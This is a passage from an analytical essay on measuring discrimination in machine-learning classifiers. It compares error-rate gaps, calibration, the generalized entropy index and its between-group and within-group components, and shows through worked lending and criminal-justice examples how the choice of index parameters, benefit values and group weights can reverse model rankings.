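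- Discriminant validity: the score should not pick up something else. The overall generalized entropy index fails this test whenever it simply ranks models by their number of errors.

The most serious threat to validity comes from the true labels. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded error rates will be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of models that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need when choosing patients for extra care. Black patients often had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access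 to care. Only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black.

A bank's records can distort a score in the same way. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50 of 100 applicants would repay a loan. The records give true label 1 to all 50 in group A but to only 30 of the 50 in group B, because loan officers wrongly judged the other 20 unreliable. Model R reproduces the records exactly. Model S lends to the 100 people who would repay.

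| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gap in false positive rates, using the records | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Overall index at α = 2, using the records | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| Overall index at α = 2, using who would repay | 0.056 | 0.000 |

Under the default benefit function of Speicher and colleagues, model R scores zero for unfairness because it matches every label in the records. The index therefore ranks the discriminatory model first. Balanced residuals fail for the same reason, as Žliobaitė warned.

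The gap in selection rates ranks the two models correctly because it ignores the recorded labels. But its ranking would be wrong if the records were accurate and only 30 people in group B would repay. An auditor who sees both a large gap in selection rates and no errors at least has a reason to ask where the labels came from. Adding more measures that use the same labels does not help. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, scores based on arrests will tend to agree, which can create a false sense of security.

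Even selection rates require accurate information about who belongs to which group. Jacobs and Wallach recommend letting people report their own race or gender, and warn that inferring these from other data is likely to cause harm even when analysts are careful.

### Error-rate gaps without an unfair rule

Groups can also have different error rates even when the labels are correct and the decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a bank knows that strong applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and weak applicants a 30% chance. It lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Group A has 70 strong and 30 weak applicants, and group B has 30 strong and 70 weak.

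| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 56 strong + 9 weak = 65 | 24 strong + 21 weak = 45 |
| Refused, but would repay | 9 | 21 |
| False negative rate | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Would default | 14 strong + 21 weak = 35 | 6 strong + 49 weak = 55 |
| Accepted, but would default | 14 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The bank makes the same decision for any two applicants with the same chance of repaying, but it refuses good borrowers in group B more than three times as often as those in group A. To lower group B's false negative rate to group A's, the bank would have to lend to about 49 of group B's 70 weak applicants while still refusing all 30 of group A's. About 34 of those 49 loans would end in default.

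Such gaps can occur even when base rates are equal. If group A were half strong borrowers and half weak ones, and everyone in group B had a 55% chance of repaying, the base rate would be 55% in both groups, but the bank would refuse 27% of the good borrowers in group A and none in group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether the margin, the point at which a decision changes from yes to no, is the same for everyone. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from that point, so Corbett-Davies and Goel think the impossibility theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed criteria. They would generally estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone.

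Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate a drawback of equal error rates with data from Broward County, Florida, the source of ProPublica's figures. In these data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. (Corbett-Davies and Goel use violent offences because researchers believe these arrests reflect less police bias than arrests for minor crimes.) Suppose the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. Detaining equal shares of the Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would require cut-offs of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Courts would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk. (The paper prints the two cut-offs the other way round, but that would widen the gap between the shares detained, and the surrounding text describes the cut-off for white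 defendants as too strict.)

This is a strong objection to treating an error-rate gap as proof of discrimination, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, the average difference in punishment equals the extra time multiplied by the gap. If the rating adds 12 months, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Differences in recorded risk factors explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

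A single cut-off does not guarantee fairness either, because a decision maker can choose what information to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that practises a form of redlining by estimating risk from the applicant's neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

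Error rates suggest a problem in the first bank's case, although the rule is fair, and calibration fails to reveal discrimination in the second bank's case. Calibration does reveal that COMPAS overstates women's risk. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. These cases support using several measures, although Corbett-Davies and Goel do not draw that conclusion. They consider every measure calculated from a confusion matrix a poor test of fairness.

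### A clinical audit with several measures

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes an audit for models that predict medical risks. The paper tests the audit on 12,000 computer-generated patients for each of 16 diseases and other medical outcomes, so its results show how the audit behaves, not how real hospitals treat patients. The audit compares groups by 15 characteristics, including race, sex, income and insurance, and reports several measures for each. One is the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Another is the calibration error, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened to the patients.

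Roy and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparities between patients with different types of insurance. They first rescaled each group's predicted probabilities to fit the outcomes, and then also gave each group its own cut-off. The table shows the averages over 48 runs.

| | Equalized odds difference | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.064 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 0.518 | 0.058 |
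| Rescaled probabilities and separate cut-offs | 0.224 | 0.058 |

Rescaling improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs but reduced the equalized odds difference in only 19. Someone who saw only the calibration error would have concluded that rescaling improved fairness. Roy and colleagues say they reported several measures because a single aggregate score would have hidden this conflict.

The version with separate cut-offs is at least as good as the others on both measures, so preferring it doesn't require weighing one measure against the other, as choosing between the original and the rescaled model does. Roy and colleagues leave each hospital to decide which disparities are unacceptable, but they recommend which measure to prioritize for three uses. They choose the gap in missed cases for sepsis alerts and for predicting readmission, because a missed patient may go without needed care. They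 choose calibration for predicting death in hospital, because doctors use the probability itself when they discuss treatment with families.

Each reported measure is also a summary that can leave out detail. The calibration error is an average over the whole range of predictions, and the error in the worst part of the range was about five times that average. Reporting more detail helps, but the report can become too long to use. *FairSelect* (2026), another evaluation tool, calculates five performance metrics and six fairness metrics for single characteristics and combinations of them.

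### The case for one score

A developer eventually has to choose a model, and those who want one score argue that this requires ranking the candidates. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes a firm that keeps training new models as long as it can expect a large enough reduction in disparity. The firm cannot apply this rule until it decides how to measure the reduction.

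Using several measures together often leaves too many models to choose from. Suppose a developer has 200 models whose results on different measures are unrelated, and discards every model that some other model beats on every measure. On average, about 6 models remain with two measures, 18 with three and 67 with five. Fewer remain if the measures tend to agree, and more if improving one tends to worsen another.

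Whoever then picks a model weights the measures, even if they don't state the weights. Suppose model J has a gap of 0.10 in selection rates and 0.02 in false negative rates, while model K has gaps of 0.03 and 0.07. On a weighted average of the two gaps, J is better only if the gap in false negative rates has more than 58% of the weight. A manager who picks J after considering all the figures has implicitly made that judgement but doesn't have to defend it. With an explicit formula, critics can see the weights and object to them.

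Researchers have proposed several such formulas. Mendez and Kampik describe a combined measure with a stated weight for each component. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) averages a model's distances from the ideal value of each performance and fairness measure. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) lets developers look for the best compromise between fairness and accuracy by eye, but also suggests a loss function that penalizes models for falling short of a required level of fairness. Developers can then rank methods by their average loss.

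An official standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications, gives an AI system a single Fairness Score. According to Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, the standard first combines several fairness metrics into a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as race or gender. It then combines these indices into the Fairness Score, where a value near 1 means little bias. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom work at the centre, say this lets people judge a system's fairness "at a glance". But a system with moderate bias by both race and gender could get the same score as one with severe bias by race alone, and readers would need the Bias Index for each attribute to distinguish them.

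An agreed score also makes it harder to pick a flattering measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can add or remove protected attributes until a given metric looks good, or search for a metric on which the model looks fair. C1's developer could publish only its selection rates, which are equal, and C2's developer only its accuracy gap, which is smaller than C1's. The paper describes defences against switching metrics as "still in their infancy".

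Supporters of the fourth view can reply that a list of measures, fixed in advance and published in full, prevents this as well as a single measure does. A single target can also distort behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach recall that when US school districts judged teachers by a score based on pupils' test results, teachers began to "teach to the test" and schools manipulated their scores.

Combining measures also requires choices that are open to dispute. For example, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) defines an index of how much metrics differ in their values and in how they rank groups. It weights the two kinds of disagreement equally and leaves the effect of other weights to future work.

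A developer can rank models without combining all the measures by choosing one measure for the ranking and setting limits on the others before seeing any results. For example, a hospital could reject every sepsis model that raises too many alarms or is badly calibrated for some group, then rank the rest by the gap in missed cases between groups. Roy and colleagues recommend something close to this for sepsis, giving priority to missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms. A model that narrowly fails one limit is rejected however good it is otherwise. The limits are still value judgements, but anyone can see and challenge them.

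A court may ask a company to justify its choice of model even if the company ranked its models by a single score. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer and Raghavan, 2024) argues that no purely quantitative definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, partly because a model's results on the available data may not carry over to new cases. It concludes that the law must also rely on a standard of reasonableness. Under that standard, the company would have to explain why it was reasonable to use its score.

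## Whether inequality inside a group belongs in a discrimination score

A company that has to defend its score needs to explain which inequalities the score includes. Suppose two groups have the same size and base rate, and a bank wrongly refuses 20 good borrowers in each and makes no other mistakes. People who define discrimination as a gap between groups see none here, because neither group does worse. Speicher and colleagues count all 40 borrowers in their overall index, because each got less than they deserved. They object that most methods for making models fairer target only inequality between groups and can increase inequality inside them.

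### Three propositions about the two components

Speicher and colleagues prove that, for any index that splits into a between-group and a within-group component, minimizing the between-group component alone can raise the overall index (Proposition 3.3). For example, two developers might choose from the same models and have to reach the same accuracy. The first picks the model with the lowest overall index and, if several tie, takes the one with the lowest between-group component. The second picks the model with the lowest between-group component. If their chosen models differ on that component, the second developer's model has a higher overall index and more inequality within groups.

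The second developer's model has the lower between-group component, because that developer minimized only that component. Its overall index must be higher than the other model's, or the first developer would have chosen it. Since its overall index is higher and its between-group component is lower, its within-group component must be higher.

For example, if the classifiers C1 and C2 are the only candidates and 40% accuracy is enough, the first developer picks C1, which has the lower overall index. The second picks C2, which has no inequality between groups but more inequality within them than C1.

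The proposition compares the second developer's model with the available model that has the lowest overall index, not with the model a company already uses, so a company that narrows the gap between groups in its current model may well lower the overall index too. The same reasoning also implies that whenever the two developers' models differ on the between-group component, the first developer's model has more inequality between groups.

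Dividing the population more finely, such as by sex as well as race, can raise the between-group component but never lower it (Proposition 3.4). Suppose four equally large groups have different mean benefits, 0.8 for Black women and for white men, and 1.2 for Black men and for white women. Both races have a mean of 1, and so do both sexes, so the component is zero when the population is divided by race or sex alone, but 0.02 when it is divided by both. Kearns and colleagues call this kind of hidden disparity "fairness gerrymandering".

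The between-group component cannot fall when racial groups are further divided by gender. If everyone received the mean benefit of their finer group, such as Black women, the index would equal the between-group component for the finer groups. That component is the sum of the inequality between races, which is unchanged because each race keeps the same mean, and the inequality between men and women of the same race, which cannot be negative.

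If the analyst keeps dividing the groups until each contains one person, the between-group component equals the overall index. A supporter of gap measures who defines groups by more and more characteristics therefore moves toward measuring inequality between individuals.

The between-group component can make up any share of the total, from none to all of it (Proposition 3.5), so its share in practice has to be measured from data. The share cannot fall outside that range because neither component can be negative. All the inequality is between groups if everyone in one group has a benefit of 1 and everyone else has 0, and none of it is if half of each group has 1 and the other half has 0.

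### How much of the inequality is between groups

Speicher and colleagues compared the between-group component with the overall index on the Adult and COMPAS data, using groups defined by race and sex together. As in their accuracy experiment, they refused a growing share of people and recalculated the index each time. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the between-group component peaked at about 0.01 and the overall index at nearly 0.6. They suggest this is because there are far fewer groups than individuals.

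Group disparities look trivial in these figures because the index puts differences between group averages and differences between individuals on very different scales. For two equally large groups whose overall mean benefit is 1, a difference of d between the group means gives a between-group component of d²/8. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, and a model selects 60% of one and 40% of the other. The means are then 1.1 and 0.9, so the component is only 0.005, although the impact ratio of 0.67 is well below four-fifths. If the model misclassifies a third of all people, with as many false positives as false negatives, its overall index is 0.167, and its developer could truthfully report that 97% of the unfairness was inside groups.

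The overall index also peaks when the classifier refuses everyone, so the two peaks are a poor guide to any model a court might use.

Speicher and colleagues also tested COMPAS with groups formed from every combination of sex, race and age. The between-group share rose with the number of groups, as expected from Proposition 3.4, though part of the rise may be noise from small groups. The three trained classifiers had similar accuracy and overall indices, but the between-group share was much smaller for the random forest than for the other two, for example when the groups were men and women. The most accurate cut-offs had some of the lowest between-group components on Adult but not on COMPAS, so accuracy was not a reliable guide to that component.

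Models with similar totals can therefore treat groups quite differently. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* reports the same pattern for recommender systems on three datasets. Among methods with similar totals, some mainly favoured one group of providers, while others concentrated exposure on a few providers within each group. On a music platform, for example, independent musicians could get as much exposure on average as artists signed to major labels, even if a handful of the independents got nearly all of their group's share. Both findings are good reasons to report the components separately and not to rank models by the total.

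### What happens when a developer narrows a gap

Speicher and colleagues also tested whether reducing inequality between groups increases it elsewhere. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues that narrows the gap in false negative rates, which here are the shares of low-risk defendants rated high-risk. The method limits the covariance between a person's group and how far that person falls on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Speicher and colleagues trained logistic regression models on COMPAS under 21 settings of this limit, from no constraint to the tightest possible, and compared white defendants with all others.

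As the limit on covariance tightened, the between-group component fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. The overall index rose as the limit was tightened from 80% to 60% of the unconstrained covariance, and at some settings it was higher than for the unconstrained model.

This is evidence that the conflict can occur, but it comes from one method and one dataset, and the total rose over only part of the range. Inequality among white defendants may have risen simply because the method wrongly rated more of them high-risk. If they started with the lower false negative rate, as they did under COMPAS itself, these errors would narrow the gap between the groups. Each error gives someone a benefit of 0, which usually raises inequality among white defendants. Someone who objects to levelling down would object to this too, but could see it in the two false negative rates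 without an inequality index.

### The same total for very different models

A more basic objection is that moving all of a model's errors onto one group leaves the overall index unchanged. Under the anonymity axiom, the index depends only on how many errors of each kind the model makes.

Suppose three models each judge 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and half of each group deserves the favourable outcome. Every model makes 20 false positives and 20 false negatives.

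| | Model L | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in A and B | 10 and 10 | 0 and 20 | 20 and 0 |
| False negatives in A and B | 10 and 10 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 |
| Selection rates of A and B | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| Between-group component | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Within-group component | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Overall index | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model L treats the groups alike. Model N makes every mistake in favour of group A or against group B, yet has the same overall index as model L. Model N's between-group component is 0.02 higher, but its within-group component is 0.02 lower, so adding the two removes the only sign of discrimination.

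The index needs only the true and predicted labels. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the index easy to compute, but it is a defect for anyone looking for discrimination, since the index is calculated without group membership. Lum and colleagues regard inequality between individuals as a different problem, and observe that researchers who study fairness between individuals often end up measuring gaps between groups to test their methods. Lum and colleagues include the generalized entropy formula in their list of summary measures, but they apply it to the groups' base metrics, so it doesn't measure inequality inside groups.

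Model M is a harder case, whether or not the score includes inequality inside groups. It makes no mistakes in group A and misclassifies 40% of group B, but its between-group component is zero because the errors in group B cancel out. The index inside each group is 0 for A and 0.20 for B, which reveals the problem only if an analyst compares the two figures instead of adding them. Comparing the error rates of 0% and 40% would show the same problem more simply.

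Speicher and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to look only at inequality between groups, such as a legal duty or a wish to redress a particular prejudice.

### Who is selected inside each group

Supporters of the second view can reply that gap measures also miss some unfairness. A bank can select men and women at equal rates while choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines within-group fairness to rule this out, requiring everyone selected from a group to be more likely to have true label 1 than anyone refused in that group. In the most extreme violation, the model selects the members of a group least likely to have true label 1 and refuses the most likely, but the gap in selection rates can still be zero.

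In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) studied how much fairness methods change the order of people inside each group. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven methods with default settings, and used Kendall's tau to compare the order of people's scores before and after. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is completely reversed.

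The table shows the original model and two of the methods on the Adult data and on Dutch census data about occupations. Learning Fair Representations re-encodes the data to remove information related to the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that is trained to predict each person's group. The area under the curve here is the chance that a random person with true label 1 scores higher than a random person with true label 0 from the same group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each pair of figures lists women first.

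| Data | Method | Kendall's tau | Area under the curve | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.81 and 0.83 | 0.260 |
| Adult | Learning Fair Representations | 0.00 and 0.03 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Adult | Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 and 0.81 | 0.83 and 0.84 | 0.090 |
| Dutch census | None | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.88 and 0.85 | 0.318 |
| Dutch census | Learning Fair Representations | −0.01 and 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.000 |
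| Dutch census | Adversarial debiasing | 0.81 and 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.85 | 0.171 |

A developer choosing by the gap alone would pick Learning Fair Representations on both datasets, although it orders people inside each group no better than chance. It gets its small gaps by selecting only 0.5% of people on Adult and everyone in the Dutch data. A changed order is not harmful in itself, since adversarial debiasing also changed the order of many pairs but ranked people within both groups on Adult slightly better than the original model did. The worst result came from the Meta Fair Classifier on law school data, where it nearly reversed the order in both groups and widened the gap from 0.197 to 0.494.

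Comparing scores can also miss arbitrary treatment. One of the methods leaves every score unchanged but randomly changes decisions within each group until the groups' error rates are equal. The scores are unchanged, so Kendall's tau is 1, yet a person with a high score can lose a place while someone in the same group with a lower score gains one.

Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* that group measures are averages, so developers can improve them by changing the decisions about any of a group's members. They propose choosing people whose result depends on their group. Their method scores each member of the disadvantaged group twice, once as they are and once as if they belonged to the other group, and trains a detector to recognize those whose score would rise most. It then gives these people the decision they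 would have received as members of the other group.

Lohia and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with two protected attributes each, using 25 random splits of the data. It was the only one of three methods that consistently improved both the impact ratio and their measure of individual bias while keeping accuracy close to the original. A competing method improved the impact ratio more in five of the six cases. Lohia and colleagues also define individual bias narrowly, because changing a person's recorded race but not their neighbourhood will not detect redlining.

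An adapted version did badly in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of a system that predicts which students are on track. It changed no predictions when the protected attribute was gender. It changed 86 predictions when the attribute was age, mostly for students of unknown age, whom it treated as disadvantaged because they were the smallest group. Among students of unknown age who were not on track, the share wrongly classified as on track rose from 37% to 67%, so advisers would notice fewer of them.

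### Equal scores, different people

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and the same gap between groups but favour different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several fairness methods to five datasets, tuned them where possible to similar results, and compared each method's decisions with those of an unconstrained model. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them.

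That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because a single method that changes few decisions keeps the overlap low whatever the others do. On the credit data, one method changed about 0.4% of decisions and another about 18%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2%. Repeated runs of the same method give stronger evidence. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times and counted the people whose decisions it changed in every run.

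| Method, on the Adult data | Decisions changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.06% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Threshold optimization | 8.6% | 8.5% |

Threshold optimization sets a separate cut-off for each group, and reject option classification changes the decisions the model is least certain about. Both start from the original model's scores, so they affect nearly the same people in every run. With exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a new model under a fairness constraint, a person's result depended largely on the run. More than 37% of its changes on the Adult dataset also did nothing to narrow the gap between men and women, because they turned a woman's acceptance into a refusal or a man's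 refusal into an acceptance.

Similar scores can also hide different numbers of places. On Adult, the unconstrained model selected 28% of men and 9% of women. Learning Fair Representations selected 17% of men and 18% of women, while reject option classification selected about 9% of both. Their accuracy was 82% in both cases, and their impact ratios were 93% and 90%. (Tuning clearly matters, since Learning Fair Representations selected almost nobody on Adult when Goethals and colleagues used its default settings.)

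The methods also did not benefit everyone inside a group. They raised the impact ratio on the Adult dataset to about 90% or more overall, but it generally stayed below 50% among people under 26. The ratio is unstable for that age group because few of its members earn more than $50,000, but a young woman could still reasonably object that the overall figure did not describe her chances.

### When a new order is justified

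Some researchers want models to keep the original order inside each group. *Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) counts a decision as unfair if a fairness constraint changes it from acceptance to refusal for someone in the disadvantaged group, or from refusal to acceptance for someone in the other group. On the Adult dataset, a neural network trained to narrow the gap in selection rates made the following changes among 16,281 people.

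| | Refusal became acceptance | Acceptance became refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 350 | 13 |
| Advantaged group | 86 | 945 |

Only 99 people moved in the wrong direction. When Kim and colleagues added a second constraint to discourage such moves, the number fell to 46, and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.7% to 83.9%. The problem was larger on COMPAS, where the constraint on the gap moved 14% of the worse-affected group in the wrong direction, and the second constraint reduced this only to 12%. With a simpler linear model on COMPAS, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.8%, contrary to Kim and colleagues' conclusion that their approach does not sacrifice accuracy.

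Kim and colleagues stress that their idea differs from the within-group component of Speicher and colleagues, although both are called within-group fairness. A model can keep everyone in the original order and still make many mistakes inside a group, which gives people very unequal benefits. Evidence that fairness methods reorder people therefore does not directly support adding the within-group component to a score.

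Keeping the original order is fair only if that order was right. Kim and colleagues assume that past discrimination distorted comparisons between groups but not between members of the same group, and they admit that this needs more debate. Goethals and colleagues prove how much the fairness of keeping the order depends on this assumption. If past discrimination multiplies every woman's score by 0.9 and leaves men's scores correct, a woman needs a true chance of about 0.56 to meet a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 corrects this exactly.

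Now suppose that discrimination affects only mothers and multiplies their scores by 0.8. A mother with a true chance of 0.6 has a score of 0.48, while a woman without children who has a true chance of 0.5 keeps a score of 0.5. No single cut-off for women can select the first and refuse the second. According to the theorem, separate cut-offs can reproduce the best fair decisions if and only if the scores rank people correctly inside each group. If the scores rank people incorrectly, a developer may need to reorder them, even when the new order looks worse according to the recorded labels.

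Biased labels also limit the usefulness of the within-group component. If the labels understate how many mothers deserve the favourable outcome, a model that corrects the bias appears to make more false positives, and the index counts these as inequality inside the group. Using separate cut-offs for each group has practical limits too. Goethals and colleagues note that treating otherwise identical people differently because of a protected attribute may be unlawful, and that an organization may not know who belongs to which group.

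### What evidence could settle

One factual question in the dispute is how often narrowing a gap worsens the choice of people inside groups. Researchers could test this by comparing models that match in how many people they select from each group. The between-group component is then the same for every model, and the within-group component rises only if a model makes more errors in some group. For yes-or-no decisions, this test needs only each group's error rate. For models that give scores, Goethals and colleagues recommend a similar approach, comparing how well each model ranks people inside each group before choosing the cut-offs.

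A bank cannot tell from the records used to train the model whether the original order was biased. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. If mothers repaid more often than other women with the same score, the bank would know that its scores were wrong inside the group.

If a bank wrongly refuses good borrowers equally often in every group, no experiment can show whether those borrowers have suffered discrimination. Someone who defines discrimination as the disadvantage of one group relative to another will call this a different kind of wrong and leave it out of the score. Someone who wants to know which model treats people less unfairly overall has reason to count it. The first position fits the word "discrimination" better, and models L and N show what goes wrong when a single total is used to measure both. But a developer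 who takes the first position should still check the error rates inside each group before choosing a model, because otherwise Learning Fair Representations with its default settings would rank first.

A developer who wants a single score to reflect both kinds of inequality has to give the between-group component extra weight, because it has no influence of its own in the plain sum. Counting it twice would give model N a score of 0.12 and model L 0.10. Model M would still tie with model L, and choosing the weight would be another value judgement.

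## How the choice of index, benefit values and groups changes the ranking

A developer who has decided whether to count inequality within groups must still choose a value for α, a benefit for each kind of decision, and a way to weight groups of different sizes. Reasonable people can choose differently, and these differences can reverse the ranking of two models even when the models' decisions stay the same.

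Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants deserve a loan. A lenient model accepts all 50, but also accepts 20 of the others. A strict model refuses everyone undeserving, but also refuses 10 people who deserve a loan. With the default benefits of Speicher and colleagues (2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a false negative), both models score 0.056 at α = 2, although the lenient one makes twice as many mistakes.

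### What α decides

If the lenient model wrongly accepts 30 people instead of 20, the tie breaks, and the winner depends on the index.

| Index | Lenient model (30 false positives) | Strict model (10 false negatives) | Less unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized entropy, α = 0 | 0.054 | infinite | Lenient |
| Generalized entropy, α = 1 (Theil index) | 0.058 | 0.105 | Lenient |
| Generalized entropy, α = 2 | 0.062 | 0.056 | Strict |
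| Generalized entropy, α = 3 | 0.069 | 0.039 | Strict |
| Gini index | 0.162 | 0.100 | Strict |

The ranking switches at an α of about 1.8. Fidelity's Jurity library offers both the index at α = 2 and the Theil index, so a user could get opposite rankings from the two functions.

When errors are rare, α sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error: one false negative adds about as much to the index as (α − 1) / (2^α − 1 − α) false positives. Suppose a model's only errors are false positives, which affect a small share f of people. The average of b^α is then 1 + f(2^α − 1), and the mean benefit raised to the power α is about 1 + αf. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives about f(2^α − 1 − α). The same steps for a small share g of false negatives give about g(α − 1). The formula divides both results by α(α − 1), which cancels in their ratio.

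| α | False positives that count as much as one false negative |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |

A court that considers wrongful detention twice as bad as wrongful release would therefore need an α of about 1.2, and one that considers it ten times as bad would need about 0.3. At the usual α of 2, the two errors count equally when both are rare. When errors are common, false negatives count for more, which is why 10 wrongful refusals could tie with 20 wrongful acceptances.

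With α = 3, a wrongful release counts as twice as bad as a wrongful detention. Few developers would choose this value if they knew that, but the axioms allow it, and a developer who thinks of α only as "sensitivity to high benefits" might not notice the effect.

### Benefits without a natural zero

Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that a fairness notion fixes only the order of the four outcomes, from most to least desirable. The size of each benefit depends on the task and may be hard to determine, but the ranking of models depends on these sizes as well as the order. The next table compares the same strict model with a lenient model that wrongly accepts 15 of the 100 applicants. All scores use the overall index at α = 2.

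| What the benefits represent | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative | Lenient | Strict | Less unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome relative to desert (default) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.056 | Lenient |
| The default plus 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0125 | Strict |
| A correct decision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.056 | Strict |
| Getting the loan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.750 | Lenient |
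| A loan that helps only if repaid | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.061 | Strict |

The first two rows have the outcomes in the same order, with the same differences in benefit between them. Even so, adding any constant above about 0.41 to every benefit reverses the ranking of the models. The index divides the variance of the benefits by twice the square of their mean. Adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged but raises both models' means, so the lenient model loses much of the advantage its higher mean gave it.

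Researchers have used several of these versions. Jin and colleagues set the benefit of a correct decision at c, let an error add or subtract a, and require c to exceed a by at least 1. The default benefits, with c = a = 1, break this rule. With a = 1, the smallest c they allow is 2, which gives the second row of the table. They advise choosing a small α and a high ratio of c to a because the score from a sample is then closer to the true one, but they warn that too high a ratio makes every score very small. These are good statistical reasons, but they are unrelated to which errors are worse. As the ratio rises, the index at α = 2 comes to depend only on the variance of the benefits, in which the two kinds of error count equally.

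*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* follows Speicher and colleagues in using α = 2 but uses the benefits in the third row, which are 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The overall index then equals half of (1 / accuracy − 1), so it ranks models by accuracy alone. Its results are not comparable with scores from the default benefits, which measure a different quantity under the same name.

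The underlying difficulty is that these benefits, unlike income, have no natural zero. A false negative has a benefit of 0 only because Speicher and colleagues added 1 to avoid negative numbers. No index that satisfies the transfer principle can stay the same both when every benefit is multiplied by a positive number and when every benefit goes up by the same amount. Suppose two people have benefits of 0 and 2. Halving both gives 0 and 1, and then adding 0.5 to both gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the index would have to be the same for 0.5 and 1.5 as for 0 and 2. But moving half a unit from the better-off person to the worse-off one also turns 0 and 2 into 0.5 and 1.5, and under the transfer principle this must lower the index.

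An analyst therefore has to give up one of the two properties. The variance does not change when every benefit rises by the same amount, and it ranks the strict model ahead in both of the first two rows (0.09 against 0.1275). But it changes with the unit of measurement, so an analyst can compare variances only between models scored on the same benefit scale.

### Large groups and small groups

Group size affects the between-group component through both the variance of the group means and the overall mean benefit. In Speicher and colleagues' example with groups of 70% and 30%, the component was 0.06 for one classifier and 0.04 for the other, though both had a gap of 0.2 between the groups' mean benefits. The variance of the group means is 0.0084 for both classifiers. The scores differ only because the calculation involves dividing by the overall mean benefit, which is 0.26 for the first classifier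 and 0.34 for the second.

Group size has a more direct effect when a very small group does badly. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, all its members deserve the favourable outcome, and a model refuses them all while classifying everyone else correctly. The gap in mean benefit is 1, but the between-group component is only 0.005, the same as in the earlier example of two equal-sized groups with selection rates of 60% and 40%.

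The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether an index gives equal weight to each person or to each group. For example, two groups might each make up 49.5% of the population and a third 1%. Model V completely excludes the smallest group, while Model W moderately favours one large group over the other.

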